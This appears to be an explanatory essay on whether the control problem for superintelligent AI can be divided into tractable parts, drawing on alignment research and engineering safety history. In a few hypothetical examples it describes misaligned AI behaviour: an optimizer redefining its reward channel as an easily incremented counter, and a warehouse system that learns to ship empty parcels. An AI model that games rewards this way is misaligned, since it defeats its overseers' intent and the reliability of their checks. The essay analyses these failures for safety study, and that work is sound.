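# Can the problem of controlling a superintelligent agent be broken into tractable parts?

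## What it means to break the control problem into parts

The control problem is the question of how people can keep an agent more capable than themselves from causing catastrophic outcomes. It is most acute for a superintelligent agent, a system that pursues goals and outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. People could try to give such a system goals that match their own, limit what it can reach, or oversee it by checking its work and stopping it when something looks wrong. Each approach is difficult because the people using it are less capable than the system they are trying to control.

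Decomposition means dividing a problem, a system or a safety argument into parts that people can handle separately and then combine. Engineers usually treat large systems this way. The makers of an airliner, for example, divide it into engines, wings, hydraulics and software, make each part safe, and then argue that the assembled aircraft is safe to fly. If the control problem divides well, many groups can work on it at once, and progress on one part is useful even while others remain unsolved. But if it divides badly, solving more sub-problems may be poor evidence that anyone could control the agent.

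### Research, system and argument

Talk of breaking up the control problem can refer to the research, to the machine or to the case for its safety.

Dividing the research means listing questions whose answers would together amount to a method of control. This can greatly reduce the work. *My decomposition of the alignment problem*, an essay on alignment (the part of the control problem that concerns an AI system's goals), explains why in terms of degrees of freedom, the separate choices that a designer has to get right. If two sub-problems are independent, researchers can search for a solution to each separately, so the sizes of the two searches add rather than multiply, as they would if each sub-problem depended on the other and researchers had to search through the combinations.

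The same essay also divides the system, considering only AI systems with three components: a world model that represents the environment, a search module that finds a plan for whatever goal it receives, and a targeting process that supplies the goal. Most of the alignment work would then be on the targeting process. This is an assumption about how future systems will look, since a neural network does not come with these components labelled. The essay concedes that, even in a system with this structure, the targeting process depends on the other two components, and requirements on the goal will affect the design of the rest of the system.

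Developers can also divide the argument that a system is safe. They usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. One branch might give evidence that the system cannot leave its servers, and another that it would not try. Both branches could be about a single neural network that isn't divided into modules. Even when a system does have separate modules, developers may still need one long argument about how all of them behave together.

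### The composition claim

People who divide any of these also need a way to reason from the parts back to the whole. Each part needs a specification that states, precisely enough to check, what the part must and must not do. An interface between parts is everything one part may assume about another, including things nobody thought to write down. The composition claim is that if every part meets its specification and the interfaces hold, the whole is safe.

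That claim needs its own support, because it can be false even when every part works. *The Plan* (2023), a research agenda for alignment, gives an example. One team has to make a big pile of rocks and another has to test widgets, and the two are supposed to need to consult each other only about the budget for building space. A member of the widget team proposes removing all the rocks, which are in the way, and installing a giant resonator that will shake the whole building. Neither idea affects the space budget, so the manager approves both without asking the rock team. Everyone has followed the agreed interface, but it doesn't cover removing the rocks or shaking the building.

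If the composition claim holds, people can use it to calculate a bound on the probability of catastrophe. A bound is a justified upper limit on the probability or size of a failure. A catastrophe would require at least one part or interface to fail, so its probability cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities of those failures. For example, if there are ten parts and interfaces in total, each with a failure probability of at most one in a thousand, the probability of catastrophe is at most one in a hundred. The failures need not be independent, but the sum has no bound unless every probability in it has one.

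A useful division of the control problem has to meet three conditions. Solving all the parts must solve the whole problem. People must be able to work on each part without first settling the others. And each part must be tractable, meaning that people have a realistic prospect of solving it with the time and knowledge they have. Meeting one condition alone is easy. For example, splitting the control problem into "find a safe design" and "build it" meets the first condition but leaves nearly all the difficulty in one part.

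### Simon's watchmakers

The best-known account of when parts can be treated separately comes from Herbert Simon, a social scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) introduced it with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers telephone often, and whenever a watchmaker puts down his work to answer, any unfinished assembly falls to pieces. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, which makes 111 small assemblies.

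If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus completes a watch with probability 0.99^1000, or about 44 times in a million attempts, while Hora completes an assembly with probability 0.99^10, or about nine times in ten. Tempus loses about 100 parts' worth of work per interruption, and Hora loses about five. Allowing for Hora's 111 assemblies, Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. That estimate is rough. The expected number of placements for an assembly of n parts is (0.99^−n − 1)/0.01, or about 2.3 million for Tempus and about 1,170 for all of Hora's assemblies. The ratio is therefore nearer 2,000, which would still put Tempus out of business.

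Simon's other illustration is more directly relevant to research. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so a thief who tries combinations blindly would have to test, on average, half of the 100^10 combinations, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can find the settings one dial at a time and needs about 500 trials.

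Working on a combination lock one dial at a time saves a thief work only if each dial clicks when it is right, so that he can confirm it before the door opens. A sub-problem of control has the equivalent of a click if researchers can confirm its solution before anyone runs the complete agent. A mathematical proof might provide that confirmation, but it is much harder to say what would confirm that people have chosen a good goal. A list of sub-problems whose solutions can't be confirmed this way may save very little work, however sensible it looks.

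Simon called systems that can usefully be divided into parts "nearly decomposable", meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. His example is a building with perfect insulation on the outside, good insulation between rooms, and flimsy partitions between the cubicles in each room. After several hours the cubicles in any one room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ. After several days the whole building is almost uniform. In the short run each room behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough. The rates of heat flow between pairs of cubicles form a matrix whose large entries are in blocks, one per room, and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε.

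Simon thought such systems were common in nature, though extremely rare among all conceivable systems. Even so, he had to loosen the definition for the economy, because consumption is strongly linked to most other sectors. In his introduction to a reprint of the paper, Paul Cilliers calls the general assumption "a little optimistic" because the connections that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict.

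A safety argument has to exclude rare events, but the thermometer result concerns only approximate behaviour. Simon remarked that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong and very specific interactions over great distances. Two rooms can be almost independent in temperature while a cable between them carries a critical message, and a small average interaction between the rooms does not limit that message's effect.

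### Four problems from 2005

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, offered an early division of the control problem on SL4, a mailing list about advanced technology. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Technical definitions of FAI*, had in mind a "recursively self-improving optimizer", a program that pursues a goal and repeatedly rewrites itself to pursue it better. (FAI stands for Friendly AI, his name for an AI whose effects remain good.) He wanted an invariant, a property that provably survives every rewrite, and he split the task into four:

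1. Specify a class of invariants precisely enough that someone could prove that a self-improving optimizer stays within one.
2. Given an invariant, design an optimizer that proves that it follows it.
3. Devise a formal protocol for translating a human intention into an invariant, and for verifying the translation.
4. Intend something good.

The list is plausibly sufficient, but its parts are not fully independent. Yudkowsky noted that the protocol for translating intentions interacts strongly with the choice of a class of invariants, because the class must be able to express whatever the protocol produces. Researchers who choose the class first may find that it cannot express what people want, while those who start with the translation may end up with an invariant that nobody can prove anything about.

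Yudkowsky also showed how the proof could succeed and the whole still fail. In his example, an optimizer has a proven invariant of maximizing its "reward channel", which the programmers think of as a big green button. The program could redefine the channel as an internal counter, which is easy to increment, and the theorem would remain true. He hoped that a formal check on the translation would guard against this, but guessed that such a check might reach "say, 90% probability", whereas the behaviour of transistors allows near-certainty. Under the rule for adding failure probabilities, the remaining 10 percent is so much larger than the other terms that perfecting the proof would hardly improve the bound on the whole.

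### Outer and inner alignment

A later division follows the way developers build neural networks. They choose a training objective, a numerical score of how well the network does, and adjust the network's parameters until the score is good. Outer alignment is the problem of specifying an objective that matches what people want. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the trained system to adopt that objective as its goal. Suppose a company trains a system to run a warehouse and rewards it for every parcel that leaves the building. If the system learns to send out empty parcels, the company has failed at outer alignment. The company would fail at inner alignment if it rewarded exactly the right thing but the system learned to care about red parcels, because every urgent parcel in the training data happened to be red.

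If the system's goal matches the training objective, and the objective matches what people want, then the system's goal matches what people want. Safe behaviour also requires competence, because a system with a good goal may pursue it badly in unfamiliar conditions. Researchers can instead divide the problem into getting good behaviour under the conditions of training and getting that behaviour to carry over acceptably to new conditions. This second approach doesn't assume that the system has an inner goal. Combining one desirable property from each approach does not guarantee good behaviour. A system could have a goal that people would approve of and still behave badly, because it is bad at achieving that goal and very good at scoring well on a training objective that people would not approve of.

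Alex Turner rejects the split between outer and inner alignment. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner worked, describes the strategy he criticizes: capture what people want in a loss function (a training objective that measures errors), train on it, and get the system to care only about optimizing it. In the post itself, Turner argues that people don't need an objective that is safe for a smart agent to optimize directly, and that producing one seems harder than the entire alignment problem. He argues that a loss function shapes the network during training and doesn't have to represent what anyone wants faithfully. If he is right, solving both parts may well be enough to solve the original problem, but one part is harder than that problem.

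The weight of this objection depends on how exact the objective would have to be. *The Plan* shows that if the objective differs from people's true values by at most ε in every situation, the option that scores best on the objective falls short of the truly best option by at most 2ε. This is because the first can look better than it is by ε, and the second worse than it is by ε. Small errors are therefore tolerable if they stay small everywhere. The danger is in situations where the objective is no longer even roughly right, as in the story of the Soviet nail factory that had to maximize the number of its nails and made useless tacks. So the objective doesn't have to be perfect, but the requirement is still hard to meet because the bound has to hold in situations that nobody has tested.

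### Where the joints are

Alignment researchers have also disagreed about what makes a division good, in an exchange that began with an attempt to chart the two routes just described. One side objected that a complete set of necessary sub-goals can still divide the problem badly. Machine learning already has natural components: the training data, the objective, the training algorithm, the network's architecture and its initial parameters. Ideally, each sub-problem would involve only one or a few of these. Outer alignment would concern only the objective, and inner alignment only the architecture, the initial parameters and the algorithm. Separate teams could then solve their sub-problems without undoing one another's work, which they cannot do if some component is involved in every sub-problem. *The Plan* similarly holds that the problem itself determines which divisions are good, and that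 people have to discover them by studying it.

The reply came from the history of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Before finding it, Scott Garrabrant listed smaller properties that he wanted such a method to have. He invented systems with one property each, then systems that combined more and more of them, and finally a system with all of them. The finished method has no parts that correspond to those properties. Solving a sub-problem was useful even when the solution could not be combined with the others, because it showed that the property was achievable and suggested other ways to achieve it.

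Both sides have a point, because the objection is about divisions that let people build a system in pieces and assemble it, while the reply is about divisions that help people think. The reply's author conceded that the first kind would be better to have. The example does show that research can benefit from sub-goals without any composition claim. It doesn't help someone who needs that claim for a safety case, since achieving each property separately does not produce one system that has them all. Garrabrant could also discard each failed attempt without consequence. Nor does the example help methods such as factored cognition, which recursively splits a hard question into questions small enough to answer in isolation, because a single sub-question that can't be split small enough can block the answer.

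A problem can be solvable even if it cannot be broken into parts. A safe whose dials do not click when set correctly still has a combination that opens it, but a thief cannot find it one dial at a time. If the control problem is like that, people would have to find the whole solution at once. Unlike the thief, they might not be able to keep trying after a wrong guess.

A problem can also divide cleanly and have one part that is unsolvable. If every method of control requires solving that part, the control problem is unsolvable, even if the other parts can be solved. If only one method requires it, as Turner believes of the perfect training objective, its unsolvability rules out that method but not the others. An argument that control is impossible because one part is unsolvable therefore has to show that every method requires that part.

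## How engineers divide large systems, and when safe parts made an unsafe whole

Engineers who build aircraft, spacecraft and nuclear reactors have relied on the composition claim for decades. Their systems have run safely for long periods, but have also had accidents in which the parts worked as designed.

### From requirements to a safety case

Engineers begin with the whole system and its surroundings. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how they do this for aircraft flight control. They first describe the environment: the aircraft, the weather, the pilots, and the sensors with their known ways of failing. They then write system requirements, which state the effect the system must have on that environment but not how to achieve it. For example, an autopilot must hold the aircraft's altitude within a stated range.

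Next, engineers divide each requirement among the parts. For a spacecraft to land gently on Mars, the radar must measure height and speed accurately enough, the engines must supply enough thrust, the software must turn measurements into engine commands quickly enough, and the legs must absorb the remaining shock. Each team receives a specification for its part, and teams whose parts connect must agree on an interface, including the units, timing and range of everything that passes between them. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because the contractor supplied navigation data in English units and the navigators assumed the data were metric.

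Engineers also add margins, or spare capacity, because parts never perform exactly as planned. The Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost ten weeks after the orbiter, had a mass margin of 15 percent at its preliminary design review. The official inquiry, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), puts a prudent margin at 25 percent or more. Several small errors can also together use up a margin. The board found no single simplification in the models of the lander's descent worrying, but thought that together they could have left the control system with too little margin.

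Each team then tests its part against the specification. Engineers join the parts into larger assemblies and test again, because a team testing one part assumes that the parts connected to it will follow the interface specification. These integration tests are most informative when conditions match real use.

Throughout this process, engineers also carry out hazard analysis. They look for combinations of system behaviour and circumstances that could cause harm, and write safety requirements to exclude them. In civil aircraft, for instance, no single fault may cause a catastrophe. A remedy can introduce its own hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers who add a fire-suppression system to an electronics bay must then ask what happens if that system fails. Engineers repeat the analysis until they find no new hazards, and present the result in a safety case.

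### Fault trees and the Reactor Safety Study

Engineers also need to know how likely each hazard is, and a fault tree helps them estimate this. It starts from one unwanted event, such as a reactor losing its cooling, and works backwards through the possible causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur to produce an event, and an OR gate joins causes that can each produce it alone. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile.

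Suppose a reactor loses cooling if both of its pumps fail or if the power supply they share fails. Each pump fails with probability 0.01 and the power supply with probability 0.0005. If the pumps fail independently, both fail with probability 0.0001, and including the power supply raises the probability of losing cooling to about 0.0006. A third pump would hardly help, since the power supply accounts for five-sixths of that risk.

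The probability that a backup fails depends on maintenance as well as design. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre quickly, but may not notice a flat spare until it is needed. If a backup breaks on average once in 50 years and someone inspects it once a year, a breakdown stays hidden for an average of six months, so the backup is out of order about 1 percent of the time.

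Probabilistic risk assessment combines fault trees with event trees. An event tree runs forwards from an initial mishap, such as a burst pipe, and branches on whether each safeguard works. Analysts multiply the frequency of the mishap by the probabilities along a branch to get the frequency of the resulting accident, then estimate the damage.

The first large use of the method was the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, which a team under the MIT nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen completed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975. The team studied two reactors in detail and estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study's executive summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites.

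In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the method was sound and deserved wider use, but that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its numbers. The group could not say whether the estimates were too high or too low. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after coolant escaped through a stuck valve and the operators misread what was happening. The study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that had preoccupied regulators. Its ranking of the dangers was therefore useful, but nobody could trust its estimate of the total risk, which is needed to bound the probability of a catastrophe.

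### One cause, several safeguards

Much of that uncertainty concerns common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once. Suppose two barriers stand between a fault and a catastrophe, and each fails with probability 0.001 when needed. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Now suppose 10 percent of each barrier's failures come from something that disables both, such as a fire or a mistake by the maintenance crew. Such a shared failure has a probability of 0.0001. Separate failures of both barriers add 0.0009 × 0.0009, or less than one in a million. The probability that both fail is therefore about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the original figure.

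In what engineers call the beta-factor model, if each of two barriers fails with probability p and a fraction β of failures have a shared cause, both fail with probability βp + ((1 − β)p)². Adding more barriers shrinks only the second term. If p is one in a thousand and β is one in ten, a third barrier would reduce the risk to one in a billion if all failures were independent. But if the shared cause, such as a fire, disables the third barrier too, the risk stays at about one in ten thousand. The shared term is smaller than the independent one only if β is below p, which here means that fewer than one failure in a thousand has a shared cause. Confirming that by observation would require seeing thousands of failures of barriers that rarely fail.

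WASH-1400 handled the problem by taking the geometric mean of the failure probabilities under complete independence and complete dependence. For these two barriers that gives about 0.00003, a third of the correct figure if 10 percent of failures have a shared cause. The formula can't replace knowledge of what the barriers have in common.

Such causes can be hard to foresee. In March 1975, while Rasmussen's team was finishing its work, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to the foam sealing around some cables. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled several emergency cooling systems that were supposed to back one another up.

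### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers can try to avoid shared causes of failure by making safeguards different from one another. In N-version programming, an idea from the late 1970s, several programmers separately write programs from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the majority decides the output. If the programs fail independently, a majority will very rarely be wrong.

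In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested that assumption by having 27 students at two universities each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

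Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst passed more than 99 percent of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, more than one program failed, and on two of those, eight did. If the programs had failed independently, at the rates observed for each, more than one would have failed on only about 126 tests. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

The shared faults affected programs from both universities, so having the same teachers can't be the only explanation. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the second case. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every test that the second failed. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem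 are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places even when they work alone.

Voting would still have been worthwhile. On average across all 2,925 possible sets of three programs, calculated from the published counts, at least two of the three failed on about 37 tests in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. If a vote fails whenever at least two programs do, voting cut the failure rate by a factor of about 19. But if the programs had failed independently, the rate with voting would have been only about one in a million, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated that rate by a factor of more than 30.

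The experiment covered a single problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs, and they did not conclude that the method never works. Some of the method's supporters still objected, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed the work. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that safety-critical software must fail so rarely that no practical experiment could show its versions to be independent. Interest in the method has recently revived because language models have made extra versions cheap to write, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), but the lower cost does not make shared mistakes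 any less likely.

### Mars Polar Lander

Different kinds of parts can also fail together because their designers left something out of an interface. The Mars Polar Lander stopped transmitting as planned on 3 December 1999, shortly before it entered the Martian atmosphere, and nobody heard from it again.

Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software had to shut down the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 metres, and the movement usually produced a brief false signal of contact. The engineers knew this and wanted the software to ignore such signals, but the requirement given to the software designers did not describe them.

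A later part of the JPL Special Review Board's report, *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, traces the effect of the false signals through the code. The software checked each sensor 100 times a second and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. Many of the false signals lasted long enough to produce two such readings. The software was designed to act on the record only after the radar detected a height of 40 metres. At that point it checked the sensors again and would have disregarded any that still indicated contact. By then the legs had been still for about a minute, so the sensors gave correct readings and passed the check. But the false touchdown was still in memory, so the software would have shut down the engines at once. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the intended 2.4. One extra line of code, which the next Mars lander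 project added, would have cleared the false record.

This could have happened even if the sensors and the software each met their written requirements. The board could not confirm the explanation because the lander sent no data during its descent. It listed six other plausible causes but had little doubt that this one was right.

A fault tree did not prevent the loss of Mars Polar Lander. After the Mars Climate Orbiter failed, JPL assembled more than 50 senior specialists, who drew up a fault tree for the landing that included a false touchdown signal. They dismissed this danger because of the contractor's description of how the software was designed and tested, which turned out to be wrong. No one had tested the touchdown software with the lander in its flight configuration.

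The project had never made a formal fault tree for the whole lander. It had mostly worked upwards from the failures of individual parts, and the JPL Special Review Board thought that engineers who work this way can lose sight of the system among the details. After the loss, investigators used a fault tree and found another error. If the main radio receiver had failed during descent, the software would have waited for a command from Earth before starting the timer that switched to the backup receiver. The failed receiver could not have received that command. Design reviews and tests had missed this.

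Dividing the budget also made the loss harder to learn from. The project had decided to fund only equipment that directly helped this lander reach the ground safely, so it left out the equipment for sending data during descent. The board thought the decision justifiable for the project but not for the Mars programme as a whole, because the teams building later landers needed to know what had gone wrong.

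### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 failed because of a part that had worked well on an earlier rocket. On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its first flight, Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded at a height of about 3,700 metres. *Ariane 501* (1996), a summary from the European Space Agency, records that the flight was normal for 36 seconds and that both inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's position and movement, then failed.

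The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains why. The units came from Ariane 4, with nearly the same software. One calculation converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number always fitted on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster, and the number became too large. This is the overflow error in the title of SIAM News' *Inquiry Board Traces Ariane 5 Failure to Overflow Error*.

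The software handled the overflow as a hardware fault. As its specification required, it shut the unit down and sent out diagnostic data. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer processed the diagnostic data as flight data and turned the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

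The calculation had no use after lift-off. The designers of Ariane 4 had let it run for the first part of the flight so that they could restart an interrupted countdown quickly, and nobody removed it for Ariane 5. They had also protected four of seven similar variables against overflow and left three unprotected to save processor time, because they believed that physical limits or a large margin would keep those three in range. That reasoning depended on Ariane 4's trajectory. The unit's specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, and the engineers who tested the complete system used simulated reference units instead of real ones.

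A second unit protects well against a random breakdown in the first. But the overflow was a design error in both units, so β was one for this kind of failure and the backup added no protection.

### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he classified systems by two properties. A system has complex interactions if its parts can affect one another in ways its operators neither expect nor immediately understand. It is tightly coupled if one event follows another quickly, with little slack and few chances to step in. If a system has both properties, several small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw, and the trouble will spread before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow called this a "normal accident" because it results from the nature of the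 system, not because it happens often. In Simon's terms, such a system is not nearly decomposable during an accident, even if it appears to be during normal operation.

Perrow's leading example was Three Mile Island. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the command to close, and the operators concluded that it was shut. Perrow thought that extra safety devices could make matters worse, because they add interactions. He also saw a conflict in how to run such systems. Tight coupling requires strict central procedures, while complex interactions require staff on the spot who are free to improvise, and he doubted that an organization could do both. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and tolerating or improving most other technologies.

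Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, has disputed Perrow's leading example, Three Mile Island. Eighteen months before that accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling by mistake. They corrected the mistake in time, but the crew at Three Mile Island did not receive a clear warning about it. Hopkins therefore considers the accident foreseeable and attributes it to a failure to pass on information. Researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and found organizations that combined central rules with local initiative and had few serious accidents. These findings are good evidence against Perrow's pessimism about organizations, but they do not refute his claim that an accident will happen eventually, since a low accident rate is compatible with it. His theory is also hard to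 test because there is no agreed measure of complexity or coupling.

### Leveson's alternative

Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with Knight, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its components. A valve can open every time it receives the command and still cause an explosion, because whether opening it is safe depends on what the rest of the plant is doing. Making every component more reliable therefore does not necessarily make the system safer, and the Mars Polar Lander is one of her examples.

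Her model of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. It describes a system as a hierarchy of controllers, including software, pilots, managers and regulators. Each controller gives commands to the level below, receives feedback, and relies on a model of what it is controlling. An accident can happen when a controller's model is wrong, even if nothing has broken. The lander's software had the lander recorded as on the ground when it was still 40 metres up.

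STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the matching method of hazard analysis. Analysts first state the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure and, for each command, ask whether it could be dangerous if a controller fails to give it, gives it in the wrong circumstances, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might do any of these things.

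For the lander's command to shut down the engines, the analysts would note that the lander could tip over if the command wasn't given at touchdown or was given more than 50 milliseconds late, and would crash if the command was given in the air. They would then ask what could make the software conclude too soon that the lander had landed. An obvious answer is a false signal from the legs, but JPL's specialists had already identified that possibility using a fault tree. STPA might instead have helped earlier, by producing an explicit requirement for the software to discard signals from the unfolding legs.

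STPA is well suited to finding dangers that arise between working parts, but it doesn't produce probabilities, so it can't supply a bound without some other method. Analysts can also leave a controller or a cause off their diagram, just as they can leave an event out of a fault tree. STPA still divides the system, but into controllers and commands instead of components that may break. Leveson disagrees with older methods largely about where to divide the system and what to look for at the boundaries.

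### Why flying became safe

Civil aviation is the best evidence that engineers can divide a large system and still make it safe. Airliners are complex and tightly coupled, and thousands of suppliers make their parts. Yet in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimated that passenger deaths worldwide fell by a factor of nearly 40, from one for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

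Regulators did not get this result by approving parts and assuming that safe parts make a safe whole. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. It assesses software as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft, because hazards exist only in relation to an environment.

Bloomfield and Rushby also report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. Engineers verify this mainly with code reviews, automated checks of the code and tests, which are slow and expensive but well understood. In the accidents that did happen, the requirements were wrong or incomplete, as in the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in October 2018 and March 2019. A flight-control program, MCAS, pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor,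 and its designers had not dealt adequately with that possibility. If this account is right, engineers have become very good at making parts meet specifications, and the remaining danger is mostly in deciding what the specifications should require.

The industry has reduced that danger largely by learning from incidents. Aircraft carry recorders, and independent boards investigate accidents to find causes rather than assign blame. Since 1976, US pilots and air traffic controllers have also been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, so investigators hear about many problems before anyone dies. Regulators can then require changes to every aircraft of the same type.

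This worked under fairly demanding conditions. Engineers understood the parts well enough to predict their behaviour in untested circumstances, which Bloomfield and Rushby think is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. They also knew a lot about the environment, and trained crews operated the aircraft. Where engineers cannot model every circumstance, they can sometimes restrict operation to conditions they understand. In a nuclear plant, for example, a separate protection system can shut down the reactor if pressure or temperature leaves a stated range. New aircraft usually keep much of an older design, so experience with one carries over to the next, though Ariane 5 shows that this helps only if the conditions carry over too. Some authority was also responsible for the whole aircraft and could ground it.

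Accidents also had to be limited in size and possible to explain. Each crash killed many people, but investigators had evidence to study and the industry could still act on their findings. Even then, the correction could come late. Regulators let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash, which killed 189 people, and grounded it worldwide only after the second killed another 157.

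## Whether the engineering analogies apply to an intelligent agent

Arguments about controlling AI often use analogies to bridges, vehicles, space probes and rockets. Engineers can divide the work on each because of some fact about it or its surroundings. An analogy supports dividing the control problem only if a similar fact is true of a superintelligent agent.

### Bridges, vehicles, space probes and rockets

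The designer of a bridge knows that it must stay up and sway no more than a stated amount in a given wind under a given weight of traffic. The designer can therefore work out the load on each beam and make the beam strong enough to carry more than that. Nobody can state so briefly what a superintelligent agent should do. It is also unclear what a safety margin would be for an agent, because developers know of no quantity, like the thickness of a beam, that they could increase to make the agent safer.

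Self-driving cars are a closer comparison because they rely on neural networks. In the Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, Koopman, a vehicle-safety engineer, points out that machine learning breaks his field's usual assumptions, such as that software behaves the same way every time it runs. Even so, engineers can work on the parts separately. The essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* describes efforts to guarantee how often a car's perception fails, and suggests treating mechanical faults similarly. It is harder to combine these into a single guarantee for a car in the wider world.

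Companies can make that step easier by restricting where the cars drive. An article in Scientific American calls for regulators to require this wherever nobody has shown the cars to be safe. Companies can also collect statistics, but this takes a lot of driving. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that its cars do better. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier cites a 2016 paper on this problem that recommends measures other than side-by-side comparison. But an agent that people value because it can handle anything has no equivalent of a list of approved roads, and nobody can collect statistics on catastrophes if the first one would end the testing.

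Space probes have to work in places where nobody can test them first. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was once a physicist at a firm that built a sensor and electronics package for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (Byrnes, 2026), he recalls that the package worked the first time. His colleagues knew roughly what conditions it would face, so they could test it against heat and radiation on the ground. A superintelligent agent's future surroundings would be harder to reproduce because the agent would itself be changing them, for instance by inventing technologies the testers had never heard of.

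Rockets are the least reliable of the four. The former ExxonMobil engineer whose essay MIRI published reports that NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, and that the actual failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1 percent. Crews knowingly accept the risk, and after an accident engineers can improve the next rocket, as they did with Ariane 5. A superintelligent agent could endanger people who never agreed to the risk, and might leave nobody able to build a better one.

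### Achiam's case for ordinary safety practice

In March 2021 Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that AI developers would succeed if they adopted the safety practices common in other engineering fields. He wanted developers to look for hazards, rank them and set out the analysis so that others could follow it. He counted himself among the people worried about human extinction, but thought their wholesale rejection of these practices was "one of the dumbest mistakes" such clever people had ever made. In December 2022 he complained that almost nobody working on alignment wanted to "write a damn specification". He imagined a document of hundreds of pages listing, for each area of use, how an AI system should behave and how much error was acceptable. A year later he was pleased that researchers were starting to write such documents.

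In April 2023, Achiam argued that companies will give AI systems power because the market rewards it, so any plan that depends on AI never having power would fail. He therefore proposed to work through in detail the decisions that AI would actually make. For example, developers would need to stop it from taking financial risks that might wipe out its owners, and to limit the resources it spends on its own computing and retraining. For each domain, they would build datasets and constraints and turn these into training objectives.

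Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who collected these statements in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, agrees that ordinary safety practice is necessary. He doubts that it is sufficient, except perhaps by making developers realize that they have to stop. He objects that Achiam's plan seems to assume separate systems for well-defined tasks, while market demand is for general-purpose agents that take on vaguely described tasks.

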